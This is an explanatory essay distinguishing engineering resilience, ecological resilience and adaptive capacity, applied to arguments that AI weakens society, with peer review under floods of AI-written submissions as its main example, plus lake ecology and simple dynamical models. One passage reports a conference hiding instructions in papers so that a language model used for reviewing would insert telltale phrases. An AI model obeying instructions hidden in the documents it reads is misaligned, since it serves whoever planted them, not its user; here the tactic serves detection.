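# Three meanings of resilience in arguments that AI is weakening society

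## What it means to say that AI weakens society's resilience

Resilience, in everyday use, is the ability to come through trouble. Some people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI will gradually weaken this ability rather than destroy society all at once. For example, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms could weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues also warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

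"Resilience" has at least three technical meanings, however, and a society could be strong in one sense while it grows weak in another:

- Engineering resilience is how fast a system gets back to its usual state after a disturbance.
- Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different lasting state.
- Adaptive capacity is the ability of the people and institutions in a system to learn, adjust and so manage its resilience.

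Researchers often discuss adaptive capacity together with transformability, the ability to create a new kind of system when the existing one can no longer continue.

### One institution, three weaknesses

Scientific peer review is a useful example of how the meanings of resilience differ. Journal editors and conference organisers send each manuscript to other experts, mostly unpaid, and rely on their judgement to decide what to publish. Language models have made it easy to produce something that looks like a manuscript. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice the previous year's number. Journals on ScholarOne, a platform that handles manuscripts for publishers, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter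 of 2026 than a year earlier, according to a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing.

Publishing volume was already growing before ChatGPT. It rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, according to *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026). But AI seems to have added to the growth. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes how submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, and how the editors found that heavier AI use went with weaker prose and more rejections. This correlation comes from one journal and depends on software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, but it suggests that much of the extra load takes up reviewers' time and gives readers little.

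Suppose a journal gets a burst of such manuscripts in January, and its editors are still working through them in October although nothing unusual has arrived since. The journal has poor engineering resilience because it is slow to recover, even though its standards may be safe.

A journal that recovers faster from a backlog can be in more danger. Suppose its editors clear any backlog within weeks because the same forty reviewers always agree to review. Its fast recovery gives it high engineering resilience. But the reviewers have no spare time, so if submissions rise by another tenth, some will quit, the rest will skim, and acceptance will become almost random. The journal therefore has hardly any ecological resilience.

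The weakness may instead lie in the rules. Perhaps the editors know they should limit each author to two submissions a year, but the publisher, which earns a fee for every paper, won't let them. In that case the editors lack adaptive capacity, even if the queue of submissions is short today.

Institutions have responded to different weaknesses. AAAI tripled its programme committee, which oversees reviewing, to 28,000 members, making room for more papers under much the same procedure. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning enforced an existing rule by hiding instructions in the papers they sent out, so that a language model would insert telltale phrases into its review. They caught about 2% of authors using AI to review and rejected those authors' own papers. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms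 deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before review, changed its rules to cap the number of papers one person may submit. Of these responses, arXiv's cap is the clearest case of adaptive capacity, though arXiv does not run peer review.

Some ways of speeding up peer review may leave a journal less able to handle additional work. A reviewer who lets a language model write the report can return it sooner. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Pangram Labs, a company that makes a detector for machine-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as entirely AI-generated. The count depends on the detector, and it doesn't show whether those reviews were worse at catching flawed work. If they were, the queue got shorter, but the review process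 became less able to handle further load.

### Systems, disturbances and feedback

In this literature, a system is a set of parts that act on one another. The system of peer review, for example, is made up of authors, reviewers, editors and the rules they follow. The analyst decides where the system ends, and this choice matters because a conference that solves its own shortage of reviewers may be drawing on volunteers whom other conferences need.

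A stable state is one that a system returns to after small disturbances. For a healthy journal, it might be a three-month wait, enough willing reviewers, and decisions that mostly follow the quality of the papers. A busy autumn lengthens the wait, but by spring it is back to three months.

That busy autumn is a shock, a disturbance that ends. A continuing pressure does not end, and it can move the stable state itself, so that the system no longer has its old condition to return to. The growth in submissions looks much more like a continuing pressure. A post at The Scholarly Kitchen describes a ten-month wait in which the editor secured only one review. It would be odd to call this slow recovery, because the load that caused the delay had never gone away. Recovery speed makes sense as a measure only if the disturbance ends. A society could therefore have a good record of recovering from recessions,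 storms and epidemics, and that record would be little evidence of how it fares under a pressure that keeps growing.

Whether a disturbance dies out or grows depends on feedback, the way in which a change acts back on its own causes. Correcting feedback counteracts a change. Reinforcing feedback amplifies it, for better or worse. (Ecologists usually write "negative" and "positive" feedback, which readers easily take for bad and good.)

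Peer review contains both kinds of feedback. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross said in a University of Washington interview that effective peer review gives scientists a strong motive to be selective about where they submit. An author who expects good reviewers to see through a weak paper won't waste months submitting it to a top journal. This restraint acts as correcting feedback because it keeps the reviewers' workload down.

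The reinforcing loop starts with the same people and the same motives. PLOS's *A feedback loop of rising submissions and overburdened peer reviewers* describes how more submissions strain a limited supply of volunteer reviewers, which makes editorial decisions less predictable. Authors then submit to more selective journals, because even a middling paper now has some chance of acceptance, and this adds to the reviewers' burden again. The supply of reviewers doesn't grow to meet demand because publishing leads to tenure and promotion, while reviewing brings almost no reward. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* treats this mismatch as the root of the problem.

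The loop comes from mathematical models that Bergstrom and Gross (2026) built from the incentives of authors, reviewers and readers in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. These models show that the loop can occur, but they do not measure how far it has progressed at any actual journal. One of its links has some empirical support. The model in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) uses an assumption, drawn from ICLR's review data, that reviewers make more errors as they take on more papers.

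Near a stable state, the correcting feedback is stronger than the reinforcing feedback. If a disturbance pushes the system far enough that the reinforcing feedback becomes stronger, the system keeps moving away on its own, and removing the disturbance may not bring it back.

### Where the distinction came from

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished recovering quickly from surviving at all. He argued against ecologists who studied populations as if each had one natural balance, and against managers who tried to hold nature at that balance. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* places him in systems ecology, a young field whose members thought the standard models of predators and prey were far too simple. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) traced the habit of looking for a balance to classical physics, and warned that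 a policy of taking the largest steady catch from a fishery might make extinction more likely.

He proposed using "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with a faster return meaning greater stability. "Resilience" was its ability "to absorb change and disturbance and still maintain the same relationships" between its populations.

His best example of the difference was the spruce budworm, an insect found in the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. Each outbreak destroyed most of the mature balsam fir but spared more of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise have crowded out. Young fir then grew back and in time fed the next outbreak. The populations swung wildly, so the forest had low stability, but the swings kept all the species going.

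Fishermen landed around six million pounds of lake trout a year from Lake Michigan between 1898 and 1940. Catches then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal, though there were very few lampreys when the trout collapsed. Holling argued that decades of fishing had already used up the population's resilience without any obvious sign in the catch, and that "if it had not been the lamprey, it would have been something else". On this account, the continuing pressure of fishing left the population too weak to survive a shock. Arguments that AI will wear society down until some crisis causes it to collapse have the same structure.

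Holling (2006), in *A Journey of Discovery*, recalled that on some days he thought the whole idea was "bunk". He considered the evidence about mechanisms, such as how predators respond to the number of their prey, excellent, but conceded that the field evidence for populations flipping between states was then "only suggestive". By his account, it took decades of further study to persuade others.

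By the 1990s many ecologists were using "resilience" to mean speed of return, which Holling had called stability. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, called this sense engineering resilience and his own sense ecological resilience. He used the distinction to criticise management for constant output. In the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, herds of wild grazers came in intense bursts with pauses between them. The bursts favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favoured more productive grasses that do not, so both kinds persisted. Ranchers replaced the bursts with a moderate, constant number of cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more for a while, but then a drought that the old mixture would have survived could turn the grassland into shrub. Holling wrote that ecological resilience had fallen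 "even though engineering resilience might be great".

He also noted that the choice between the two depends on whether one assumes the system has more than one stable state. If it has only one, the only things to measure are how firmly and how fast it returns there. Ecological resilience means something only if the system could shift into another lasting state, so anyone who applies the term to a society has to show that such a state exists.

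The third meaning arose because the first two treat resilience as fixed. Gunderson (2000), in *Ecological Resilience*, compared a system's present condition to a ball in a cup. The steepness of the cup's sides sets how quickly the ball rolls back after a push (engineering resilience), and the width of the cup sets how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the rim (ecological resilience). Gunderson argued that the cup changes shape, often because people alter a slowly changing condition, such as the nutrient level in a lake. He introduced adaptive capacity for the system's ability to stay in the cup as the shape changes. Later researchers, who studied people and ecosystems together, attributed this ability mainly to the people and their institutions. They added transformability because staying in the cup is sometimes impossible or a bad idea.

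### Resilience of what, to what?

In *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), Carpenter, Walker and colleagues complained that most studies used resilience as a metaphor and few defined it in a way that anyone could measure in the field. They proposed asking "resilience of what to what?", which requires naming the condition that is supposed to persist and the disturbance it is supposed to withstand.

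Researchers studying the farming districts around the North American Great Lakes defined resilience as the ability of a lake's clear-water state to withstand a short-term rise in phosphorus washed in by weather or people. Because they had specified both the state and the disturbance, they could say what to measure, namely how much extra phosphorus the water can take before the lake turns murky for good.

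Whether we call a system resilient can depend on how we answer the question "resilience of what?" In the sheep country of western New South Wales, shrubs spread over the grass, wool prices fell and many ranchers left the land. Wool production was not resilient. But some ranchers switched to goats, which eat shrubs and whose meat had come to sell well. Carpenter and colleagues therefore thought that livestock farming as a whole was likely to prove resilient on the same land in the same years.

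They added that the period and the scale need stating too. Iron axes helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest, until so little remained that the soil could no longer recover between crops. A region may survive a drought only because the state sends supplies, and if many regions depend on such aid, the resilience of the state is in doubt. A similar question applies to AAAI's 28,000 committee members. The conference got through 2026, but if its reviewers are largely the people on whom other conferences and journals also rely, it did so partly by using reviewing capacity that those venues need.

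Resilience is also not always worth having. Carpenter and colleagues point out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. To clear a murky lake, a manager has to weaken the resilience of its murky state.

The claim that "AI weakens society's resilience" specifies neither what must persist nor whether AI is a shock or a continuing pressure. Whether steady growth in machine-written submissions threatens peer review, for example, depends on what must persist. The growth does not threaten journals' ability to fill their pages, but the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe directly threatens readers' ability to treat publication as a sign of quality. For Kasirzadeh, what must persist would be something like organised society, facing a trigger after a long build-up of harm. Kulveit and his co-authors are concerned with people's influence over their institutions, which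 could decline under continuing pressure even while the institutions ran smoothly.

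## Resilience as speed of recovery

Engineering resilience is the easiest of the three meanings to put into numbers because it is measured in time. Ecologists usually calculate the speed of recovery from equations, while engineers usually read it from a graph of lost performance.

### Return time

Take a journal whose authors normally wait three months for a decision, and suppose a busy autumn adds four weeks. Call the extra wait x. If the editors always work off the same share of whatever is extra, x changes at the rate λx, where λ (lambda) is a negative number, and after a time t the extra wait is

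x(t) = x(0) · exp(λt)

The return time, −1/λ, is the time a deviation takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting size. If λ is −0.8 a year, the return time is 1/0.8 = 1.25 years. An extra wait of four weeks would fall to two weeks after (ln 2)/0.8, or about 0.87 years, and to about a week and a half after 1.25 years. The return time is defined by a fraction because the deviation never quite reaches zero in this equation.

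λ is what remains when correcting and reinforcing feedback are set against each other. If correcting feedback alone would shrink the extra wait at a rate of 1.0 a year, and reinforcing feedback alone would enlarge it at 0.2, then λ is −0.8. If the reinforcing feedback strengthens to 0.7, λ becomes −0.3 and the return time rises to more than three years. Ecologists call this lengthening critical slowing down, and it can be a sign that a threshold is near.

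Most systems have several variables that affect one another. Near a stable state, researchers approximate such a system with a matrix (the Jacobian), whose entries give the effect of each variable's deviation on every variable's rate of change. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the growth or decay rate of one combination of deviations. The combination that decays most slowly outlasts the others, so λ is now the eigenvalue with the largest real part. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) gives the general rule that, in the long run, a deviation shrinks to at most 1/e of its previous size with each return time that passes.

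*A potential role for rare species in ecosystem dynamics* reports, from mathematical models, that rare species can determine how fast an ecosystem recovers in the long term. An ecosystem could therefore have a long return time because a few rare species recover slowly, even if nearly everything else in it has long since recovered.

### Getting worse before getting better

The return time describes the end of a recovery, which can differ from the beginning. Reactivity, which the ecologists Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell introduced in 1997, is the fastest rate at which a deviation can grow immediately after a shock. When reactivity is positive, some shocks cause deviations that grow before they fade, even in a system that always recovers.

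Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015), in *Resilience, reactivity and variability*, give an example with two species that benefit each other unequally. If x₁ and x₂ are their deviations from their usual numbers, then

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2.5x₂

dx₂/dt = 0.1x₁ − x₂

Each species' own deviation decays at a rate of 1. A shortage of the second species strongly affects the first (2.5), while a shortage of the first hardly affects the second (0.1). The matrix of these rates has eigenvalues −0.5 and −1.5, so the return time is 1/0.5 = 2 units of time. The reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrix and its transpose (rows and columns swapped), which is +0.3 here.

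If a shock pushes both species equally far below their usual numbers, the total deviation first grows, peaking about 9% above its starting size after half a unit of time. One full return time after the shock, 73% of the original deviation remains, whereas the return time might suggest 37%. If the shock hits only the second species, the first still falls, and its shortage peaks at 96% of the second's initial loss. A power cut could have a similar effect in a city whose water pumps need electricity far more than its power station needs the pumps.

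Lutscher (2019) notes in lecture slides that a system with a single variable cannot be reactive, so the journal with λ = −0.8 starts improving at once. He also notes that reactivity and speed of return are uncorrelated in larger systems, so a system with a short return time can still get worse in the first few months. This seems to matter, at least in models. *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations* (Neubert, Caswell and Solow, 2008) reports high reactivity in models of predators and prey and of nutrient cycling in lakes and forests.

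Return time and reactivity together don't fully describe a recovery. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) compares two systems that match on both measures but take substantially different paths back to the stable state. For this reason, Morr and colleagues also calculate the largest deviation that a shock of a given size can produce and when it occurs. People who live off a system may care more about that peak than about the eventual return. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) points out that a coral reef can take decades to recover from a hurricane and still count as resilient, even though people who fish there have to live with the damage in the meantime.

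### The resilience triangle

Engineers who study infrastructure and disasters count the whole loss, including the worst of it. Their standard method comes from Michel Bruneau and his colleagues, who proposed it in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes. They plotted performance Q(t), as a percentage of normal, against time. An earthquake makes the line drop suddenly, repairs bring it gradually back up, and the gap below 100% is roughly a triangle. The loss of resilience is the area of the gap:

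loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from the shock to full recovery

If a city loses 40% of its water supply and repairs it evenly over ten months, the total loss (the area between normal and actual supply over time) is ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percent-months, the same as two months with no water. A 20% loss repaired evenly over twenty months also totals 200, though residents would probably find it easier to live with. If crews repairing the 40% loss waited eight months for parts and then did all the work evenly over the next two, the total would be 360 percent-months, even though the initial drop and the date of full recovery were the same as in the first case.

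When performance recovers exponentially, the triangle's area equals the initial loss multiplied by the return time. A 40% loss with a return time of 1.25 years therefore gives an area of 50 percent-years, or 600 percent-months.

Researchers have since derived many other measures from the same graph. *Causal resilience curves* (2023) sorts these measures by magnitude (how far performance fell), duration, area, and rate (how fast it fell or recovered), and applies them to disruptions on a metro system. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) finds that most system-level measures for energy networks still come from this graph and are popular partly because they are simple. Real recoveries often don't follow a neat triangle. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) calls the triangle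 model "rather simplistic" and says few researchers had described how actual outages unfold, so it builds curves from power outages during bad weather and groups them by shape.

The main advantage of all these measures is that people can observe them. An outage has a start and an end, so two operators can compare how long theirs lasted. For example, *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, attributes 838 hours of disruption to 303 entries for Anthropic and 887 hours to 175 entries for OpenAI. The totals are close, but the average is under three hours for Anthropic and about five for OpenAI. Hours alone don't show how much of a service failed or how many people needed it at the time. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examines incidents inside Microsoft, found that the time engineers took to contain a problem differed markedly between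 language-model services and other cloud services. It also traced most of the language-model incidents to infrastructure, a finding that operators can act on.

### Returning to what?

Both methods assume that there is one state worth returning to. Holling connected this assumption with engineers' habit of designing a system for a single operating objective, on the supposition that no other stable state exists or that safeguards can keep the system out of it. This is reasonable for a water main, since people agree on what a working water main does. The assumption is harder to apply to towns. *A value-focused thinking approach to measure community resilience* (2024) argues that even defining a community's performance before, during and after a disruption is "extremely challenging".

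Whether a system looks resilient can depend on which variable we measure. Holling described how fish hatcheries on the west coast of North America made salmon catches larger and more predictable, so the fishery would have looked healthy to anyone measuring only the catch. But the good catches attracted more fishing and investment, which drove many of the less productive wild stocks locally extinct. The industry came to depend on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity then began to decline.

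A faster recovery can also be a less complete one. The soil science paper *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance* compares two hypothetical responses, one that settles sooner and one that settles closer to the state of undisturbed soil. The first is more resilient when measured by return time, and the second when measured by degree of return. Neither measure is wrong, but reporting only one hides the fact that they can rank responses differently.

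A system that recovers well from one event may still not be resilient. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) notes that a performance curve shows the outcome of a single event, whereas resilience is supposed to be a general capacity to cope. Curves from many events of different kinds are better evidence, but they cover only the kinds that have already happened or that someone thought to simulate.

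### Large shocks

The return time also holds only for small disturbances, because the matrix describes the system only in the immediate neighbourhood of its stable state. Suppose the journal's correcting feedback weakens as the queue grows and gives out entirely when the extra wait reaches ten months. A simple equation with this property, with x in months and t in years, is

dx/dt = −0.8x(1 − x/10)

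Near x = 0 this journal behaves like the earlier one, with a return time of 1.25 years. An extra wait of one month halves in about 0.93 years, close to the 0.87 that the return time implies. An extra wait of nine months takes three years to halve, and one of 9.9 months takes almost six. An extra wait of more than ten months keeps growing. Morr and colleagues describe the same pattern for many smooth systems, in which recovery time increases without limit as the starting point nears the edge of the basin of attraction. The location of that edge is a matter of ecological resilience and can't be worked out from the return time.

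### Pressure that does not end

A more basic problem is that a continuing pressure can make a system worse without changing its engineering resilience. Go back to the simple journal with λ = −0.8, and suppose that a permanent rise in submissions adds to the wait at a rate of eight weeks a year. The extra wait, x, now changes at the rate −0.8x + 8, which is zero when x is ten weeks. The journal settles there, so its authors wait ten weeks longer than they did before the rise. If another busy autumn pushes the wait up further, the journal returns to ten extra weeks, with the same return time of 1.25 years as before.

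If the pressure itself grows by another eight weeks a year every year, the wait eventually lengthens by ten weeks each year, but λ stays at −0.8 and so doesn't reflect the decline. The triangle doesn't measure it well either, because performance never gets back to 100% and the area therefore depends on whether the analyst stops counting after two years or after twenty.

Some measures deal with disturbances that persist. Arnoldi and colleagues calculated how strongly a system responds to endless random noise and to endless regular oscillation, and put the results on the same scale as the return rate. The long-term return rate always gives a stability score at least as high as the other measures, and the initial recovery rate always gives one at least as low. In some of their examples the scores differ by orders of magnitude, so a system can look very stable by its return rate and still fluctuate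 wildly under constant disturbance. But the noise and the oscillation in these calculations average out to zero, so they don't represent a lasting shift in average conditions, such as a changing climate.

An AI outage is a shock, so return time is a suitable measure of resilience to it. The spread of AI through offices, newspapers and universities looks more like the growing pressure on the journal, because nobody expects AI to be withdrawn so that society can recover. Return time is therefore a poor measure of resilience to that spread.

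### The case for recovery time

Some ecologists defend recovery time as the most useful meaning of resilience. In *Measuring resilience is essential to understand it*, Pimm, Donohue and colleagues (2019) replied to researchers who wanted to include tipping points in the definition. Pimm and colleagues used examples such as terrorist attacks, Hurricane Katrina and Ireland's potato blight of the 1840s. They argued that the shock is obvious in all these cases and the natural thing to measure is how long recovery took. Some recoveries took only days, while Ireland's population had still not returned to its earlier size when they wrote. They also argued that tipping points are hard or impossible to predict, so managers cannot measure resilience if its definition relies on them.

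They also showed how to separate the size of the fall from the speed of recovery, by timing how long a system takes to regain half of what it lost. The Dow Jones index of American share prices fell 14% after the attacks of September 2001 and regained half of that in seven trading days. It fell 23% in the crash of October 1987 and took 85 days to regain half.

For disruptions like these the defence seems right. A family without electricity wants to know when the power will be back, not how close the grid came to some other stable state. The argument is also a good reply to anyone who warns of a social tipping point but can't say what it is or how to detect it.

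Pimm and colleagues admit that they "cherry-picked" their shocks. Decades of share prices and centuries of animal counts show small disturbances on top of larger and rarer ones, rather than a steady normal level with occasional interruptions, and the longer the record, the further it tends to drift from where it began. Pimm and colleagues therefore recommend variability as a more general measure, since it doesn't require identifying a shock or a normal state. Researchers have to state the period it covers, because variability keeps rising as the record gets longer. It would also rise during a steady decline, so a researcher tracking, say, people's trust in published science would still need another way to tell whether a loss will reverse.

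## Resilience as the size of shock a system can take

A system recovers from a loss on its own as long as it is still inside its old basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which it returns to a given stable state. Beyond the edge of the basin, called the threshold, the system moves to a different stable state and doesn't recover on its own. Measuring ecological resilience therefore requires knowing roughly where the threshold lies. Shallow lakes have supplied some of the best evidence, because they can switch between clear and murky water and public agencies have monitored a few of them for decades.

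### How Lake Veluwe turned murky and cleared again

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands averages about 1.5 metres deep and was formed in 1957, when the Dutch reclaimed land from a larger lake. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) analyses more than thirty years of measurements from it. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, and meadows of stonewort, a large alga that grows like a rooted plant, covered about 60% of the lake. Sewage works and farm streams then added more and more phosphorus, which feeds the microscopic algae that cloud water. The stoneworts thinned out during the 1960s and disappeared soon after 1969, by which time summer phosphorus exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre. Dense blooms of cyanobacteria (often called blue-green algae) replaced them.

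In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus flowing into the lake by about two thirds and began to flush it with cleaner water each winter. Phosphorus and algae in the water soon fell to about a quarter of their peak levels, but the lake stayed murky. The stoneworts did not start to come back until around 1990, when the phosphorus level was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had vanished. The whole lake was not clear again until 1996.

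Scientists call it hysteresis when a system needs better conditions to recover than those at which it shifted. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, give the example of forest that turns into savanna where rainfall drops below about 1,500 millimetres a year, but returns only above about 2,000. A region with 1,700 millimetres could be either, depending on its past.

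Hysteresis arises because each state has feedback that keeps it going. In clear water, stoneworts hold the mud down, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. All of this lets in the light that stoneworts need. In murky water, cyanobacteria create a deep shade in which they outgrow their rivals, and wind and fish can stir up the mud because no plants hold it down.

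After 1979, most of the murkiness in Lake Veluwe came from loose sediment that had built up during the polluted years, and only a small part came from algae. Wind and bream, which feed by digging in the lake bed, kept stirring up the sediment. Commercial fishing in the 1990s reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stoneworts then spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels returned and helped keep the water clear by filtering it.

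Ecologists use the term "slow variables" for conditions, such as the phosphorus level and the store of loose sediment, that change gradually and set the size of the basin. The usual example is phosphorus stored in a lake bed, which can leak out for years after the pollution stops. Ibelings and colleagues found that this stored phosphorus mattered little at Lake Veluwe, partly because the lake was flushed. Managers who tracked only phosphorus there would have expected clear water long before it came.

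Nobody surveyed the stoneworts before 1969, so Ibelings and colleagues estimated their earlier extent from counts of the birds that eat them. They also acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove that a lake has two stable states, because many things changed at Lake Veluwe over those thirty years. For example, a run of cold winters in the 1980s probably helped to end the cyanobacteria's dominance. Earlier studies of algae in lakes, and of many kinds of ecosystem under stress, did not consistently find several stable states, according to *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023).

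### Thresholds and tipping points

Many writers use "threshold" and "tipping point" for the same thing, but Rocha and colleagues separate them. A threshold is the boundary between two basins. A tipping point is the level of some outside condition, such as phosphorus, at which one of the basins disappears. On this usage, the Lake Veluwe figures of 0.20 and 0.10 milligrams per litre are estimates of tipping points. Between them, at 0.15 for example, the lake could be either clear or murky, and the threshold would be some amount of stonewort below which the remaining plants could no longer keep the water clear enough for stonewort to regrow.

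A system can therefore leave its basin in two ways. A storm might tear out enough stonewort to push the lake across the threshold while the phosphorus level stays the same. Or phosphorus might rise year after year, raising the threshold amount of stonewort the lake needs to stay clear until it reaches the amount the lake has. Slow change usually makes a sudden exit easier too, because a smaller storm is then enough.

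The remedy for a murky lake depends on its phosphorus load. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) advises managers to reduce nutrients when the load is clearly above the upper tipping point, where murky water is the only stable state. If the load is well between the two tipping points, they can instead try to switch the lake to clear water by changing the food web, for example by removing fish. The Dutch did both at Lake Veluwe, though the fishing came more than a decade after the phosphorus cut.

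Real tipping points are rarely single numbers. Rocha and colleagues note that several pressures usually act at once, so the critical level of one depends on the levels of the others, and random variation blurs it further. Ibelings and colleagues expect that Lake Veluwe would not lose its clear water if phosphorus returned to 0.10–0.15 milligrams per litre, provided that managers look after the stoneworts, mussels and fish.

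### Latitude, resistance and precariousness

A system can be vulnerable because its basin is small, because it is easy to push around, or because it already sits near the edge. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, gave each of these a name:

- Latitude is the most a system can change before it loses its ability to recover. For a clear lake, it might be the share of stoneworts that could die before the rest failed to regrow.
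- Resistance is how hard it is to change the system at all. A lake has high resistance if a large dose of phosphorus barely affects its clarity.
- Precariousness is how close the system is to the threshold now. A lake that has just lost half its stoneworts in a storm is more precarious than it was the day before, even if its basin is the same size.

Their fourth aspect, the influence of larger and smaller systems, belongs to the panarchy model.

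High resistance can make up for being close to a threshold. Walker and colleagues give the example of body temperature. A healthy person's temperature is only a few degrees below a lethal one, but sweating and other regulation make it very hard to push the body that far. They attribute this resistance to a hundred million years of natural selection. Managed fisheries and most farmland are much younger, so we can't assume that strong correcting feedback protects them from a nearby threshold. The same is probably true of institutions that are only a few decades old.

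People who watch only a system's present state can easily miss a loss of latitude. In *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, biologists studied cells with an artificial genetic switch that has two stable states, one of which makes them glow brightly. They raised the dose of a chemical that acts on the switch, and at each dose they disturbed the cells in eight ways, including heat, salt and alcohol. They estimated the threshold between the states from the share of cells that had switched by the end of a recovery period. As the dose rose, the threshold moved closer to the bright state, so smaller disturbances could switch the cells out of it. Yet the cells that had not switched glowed about as brightly on average as before.

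### A model of an institution

A simple model shows how recovery speed and basin size can come apart. The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to data. Let x be the share of people who keep an institution working, such as the share of scientists in a field who still review papers carefully, and suppose that

dx/dt = r · x · (x − a) · (1 − x)

with time in years. The factors x and 1 − x are there because people respond to what others do, so a change needs both some who review and some who don't. The factor x − a sets the direction. If the share of careful reviewers is above a, the work is spread widely enough to be worth doing, and others join in. Below a, each remaining reviewer has too much to do, and more of them quit. The number r sets how quickly people react to one another.

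The share stops changing at x = 1, x = a and x = 0. The healthy state (x = 1), in which everyone reviews, and the collapsed state (x = 0), in which nobody does, are both stable. The value a is the threshold between them, because any small change away from it grows. A journal in its healthy state can therefore lose any share of its reviewers smaller than 1 − a and still get them all back.

To find the return rate, let y be a small loss, so that x = 1 − y. The equation is then approximately

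dy/dt = −r(1 − a) · y

and the loss shrinks at the rate r(1 − a). The return rate thus depends on both r and a, whereas the tolerated loss, 1 − a, depends only on a.

A "slow journal" with r = 1 and a = 0.2 has a return rate of 0.8 a year and can lose up to 80% of its reviewers. A "fast journal" with r = 3 and a = 0.6 has a return rate of 1.2 a year, which is 50% higher, but it can lose only up to 40%. Its values of r and a are higher perhaps because its reviewers respond quickly to one another but each already carries a heavy load.

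If both journals lose half their reviewers, the share at the slow journal starts to rise at 7.5 percentage points a year, and eventually all the reviewers return. At the fast journal, the share starts to fall at the same rate, and the journal collapses. The fast journal is more resilient in the engineering sense and the slow one in the ecological sense, although the same equation describes both.

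A somewhat larger loss of reviewers would reveal the problem without destroying either journal. After a loss of 20%, the fast journal gets back to 90% of its reviewers in about 1.1 years and the slow journal in about 1.2. After a loss of 39%, just under the most the fast journal can recover from, the fast journal takes about 5.6 years and the slow journal only 3.1. Ranking the journals from a record of only small losses would therefore put them in the wrong order.

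### Pressure in the model

So far the journals have faced shocks. To add a continuing pressure, suppose that each year a fraction e of the remaining reviewers stop for some outside reason, such as a growing flood of submissions:

dx/dt = r · x · (x − a) · (1 − x) − e · x

Setting this to zero shows that the healthy state and the threshold are now the two solutions of (x − a)(1 − x) = e/r. For the slow journal they are as follows:

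| Pressure e (per year) | Stable share of reviewers | Threshold | Tolerated loss (percentage points) | Return time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80 | 1.25 |
| 0.07 | 90% | 30% | 60 | 1.9 |
| 0.12 | 80% | 40% | 40 | 3.1 |
| 0.15 | 70% | 50% | 20 | 7.1 |

As the pressure rises, the stable state falls and the threshold rises, until they meet at 60% when e = 0.16. Beyond this tipping point there is no healthy state to return to. At e = 0.15 the journal still has 70% of its reviewers, but an epidemic that took away another quarter of the field would now make it collapse. With no pressure, it could have survived more than three times that loss.

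Pressure slows recovery here, unlike in the earlier equation for a journal's waiting time, because the pull back towards the healthy state weakens near the threshold.

For any r and a, the healthy state disappears when e passes r(1 − a)²/4. This threshold is one measure of resistance to continuing pressure, and it is 0.16 for the slow journal and 0.12 for the fast one. Under light pressure the fast journal does slightly better, settling at 93% when e = 0.07, compared with 90% for the slow journal. But it collapses first as the pressure rises.

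Collapse can be slow. If e rises to 0.17, just past the slow journal's tipping point, the share of reviewers takes about 47 years to fall from 100% to 20%. For about 26 of those years it stays between 70% and 50%, which editors could easily mistake for a new stable state. They could still save the journal during this period by removing the pressure, because the threshold would return to 20% and the share would climb back.

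Once fewer than 20% still review, removing the pressure entirely doesn't restore reviewing, because the collapsed state is stable at every value of e. Lake Veluwe was different, because stoneworts could return once phosphorus fell low enough. In this model, someone would have to recruit enough reviewers to bring the share back above 20%.

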